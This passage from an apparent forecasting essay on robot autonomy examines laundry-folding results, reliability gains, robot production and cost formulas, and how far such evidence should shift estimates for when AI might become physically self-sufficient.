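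The important question about data per task is whether learning each new skill reduces the data needed for the next. Within folding, it seems to. Midea's team needed roughly half as much data, on average, for each new garment as for the one before, though some of this may be because the later garments were easier. Across different kinds of work, the Robot Olympics showed only that a robot can quickly become mediocre at a new job, and nobody has shown how quickly it can then reach 99%.

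Reliability is harder to extrapolate. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Sunday would have to cut its failure rate 90-fold to get from 0.9% to 0.01%. If each doubling of the data halved the failures, which is only a guess, that would take about 90 times as much data. A folding robot doesn't need 99.99% reliability, so its success is weak evidence of how long a hospital robot would take to reach it.

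Progress in folding is almost no help in predicting how long law and trust will delay robots. A family can let a robot fold shirts without a regulator's approval, because a bad fold harms nobody. Rivière and Denain note that Uber Eats has used delivery robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and that all such services still operate only in small zones. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm that handles varied goods in warehouses, works in an area closed to people. Surveys of researchers deliberately cover only what machines could do, so their dates leave out these delays.

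### Robot numbers and prices

Robot production could become the slowest part of reaching physical autonomy. Cotra says manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and uses 10,000 a year as a working figure. Amazon has deployed more than a million warehouse robots, but most of them have little autonomy.

If yearly output starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, the total after $n$ years is

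$$N = 10{,}000\,(2^n - 1)$$

The table uses this formula and its equivalent for yearly tripling. It assumes that no robot wears out.

| Robots needed | Years if output doubles yearly | Years if output triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 100 million | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| 1 billion | 16.6 | 11.1 |

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee speaks of 100 million to a billion and allows 10 to 20 years to build them. Both views are compatible with yearly doubling, so they disagree less about how fast factories can grow than about how many robots are needed and whether the robots now in production are good enough to count as the start of the buildup.

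Durability also affects the timeline. If a robot lasted only a week, keeping 5 million at work would take 5 million new robots a week, or 260 million a year. Yearly doubling would reach that output after nearly 15 years instead of nine. The wear Lee worries about, in a motor in the elbow, would therefore add about six years in this example, and the cost of so many replacements would probably stop the growth much earlier.

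In February 2026 Rivière and Denain listed robot prices of $13,500 for Unitree's G1 humanoid, $20,000 for 1X's NEO, $40,000 for Galaxea's R1 Lite and $130,000 for the Figure 03. They estimate that a home robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at around $20,000.

What counts for adoption is the price of the work. If a robot costs $P$, works $H$ hours in its lifetime and moves at a fraction $s$ of human speed, the cost of one human hour's worth of work is

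$$c = \frac{P}{H\,s}$$

Suppose a $130,000 robot works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed. If it lasts three years, the work a person does in an hour costs about $24. If it lasts one year, the same work costs about $71. At human speed for three years, it would cost about $6. These figures leave out electricity, repairs and remote help. Speed, the missing half of the laundry milestone, therefore matters for more than scoring a survey, because a robot that works four times as fast costs a quarter as much per shirt.

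### Ten kinds of work at the pace of folding

The timeline to physical autonomy depends heavily on whether skills build on one another. Physical Intelligence presented π0 in October 2024, and Sunday reported ACT-2's results in July 2026. In those 21 months, folding went from promising laboratory trials to 99.1% success in unfamiliar homes. Suppose that physical autonomy requires ten families of tasks, such as cooking, wiring and repairs, and that each would take 21 months under the same conditions.

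If companies worked on all ten at once, they would finish in 21 months. If they worked on one after another and learned nothing that carried over, they would need 210 months, or 17.5 years. In between, suppose that each family takes a fraction $r$ of the time that the previous one took. The total in months is then

$$T = 21 \times \frac{1 - r^{10}}{1 - r}$$

| Time for each family, compared with the one before | Total for ten families |
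|---|---|
| 100% | 17.5 years |
| 90% | 11.4 years |
| 70% | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 3.5 years |

Midea's data halved from one garment to the next, which would match the last row, but garments resemble one another far more than cooking resembles wiring. There is no good estimate of $r$ across families.

The 21 months are also a doubtful unit of measurement because two different companies produced the two results, each building on earlier work, and ACT-2 was not yet a proven commercial product. Folding may have been the quickest of the ten because it tolerates mistakes.

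Working in parallel doesn't remove that problem, because the slowest family sets the finishing date. If nine families took 21 months and care of frail people took 15 years, as driverless taxis did, robots would do nine of the ten kinds of physical work in under two years but all ten only after 15. Given the same progress, a forecaster predicting household chores and one predicting Cotra's milestone could rightly give dates more than a decade apart.

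### How far to move a date

On Cotra's view, the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years is about 50%, and on Lee's it is close to zero. Someone who thought the two equally likely to be right before seeing the folding results would start at about 25%.

The folding results should then shift the person towards Cotra only to the extent that they are more likely on her view than on Lee's. They are somewhat more likely on hers if general training methods carry over to most physical work. But good folding robots are likely on Lee's view too, since folding needs neither strong hands nor a durable humanoid body. If the results were twice as likely on Cotra's view, the odds would move from 1:1 to 2:1 in her favour, and the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years would rise from 25% to 33%. The factor of two is a judgement, and someone who thinks folding is unrepresentative would choose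 a smaller one.

Dates for household robots should change more. Before 2026 it was reasonable to doubt that any robot would work reliably in a stranger's bedroom, and Sunday's test removes much of that doubt for clothes. The Manifold market, at 49% in December 2025, also covers something close to what the folding robots do, though it requires general chores and high reliability. Figure's 56% across three chores is therefore a better guide to that market than Sunday's 99.1% on one.

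Results other than folding would change the longer dates much more. If a robot learned to repair unfamiliar machines with a few hours of new data and reached 99% within months, that result might be ten times as likely on Cotra's view as on Lee's. The same person's estimate would then rise from 25% to about 45%. Humanoids that ran for a year without repair would address Lee's main objection, whether or not they could fold clothes.
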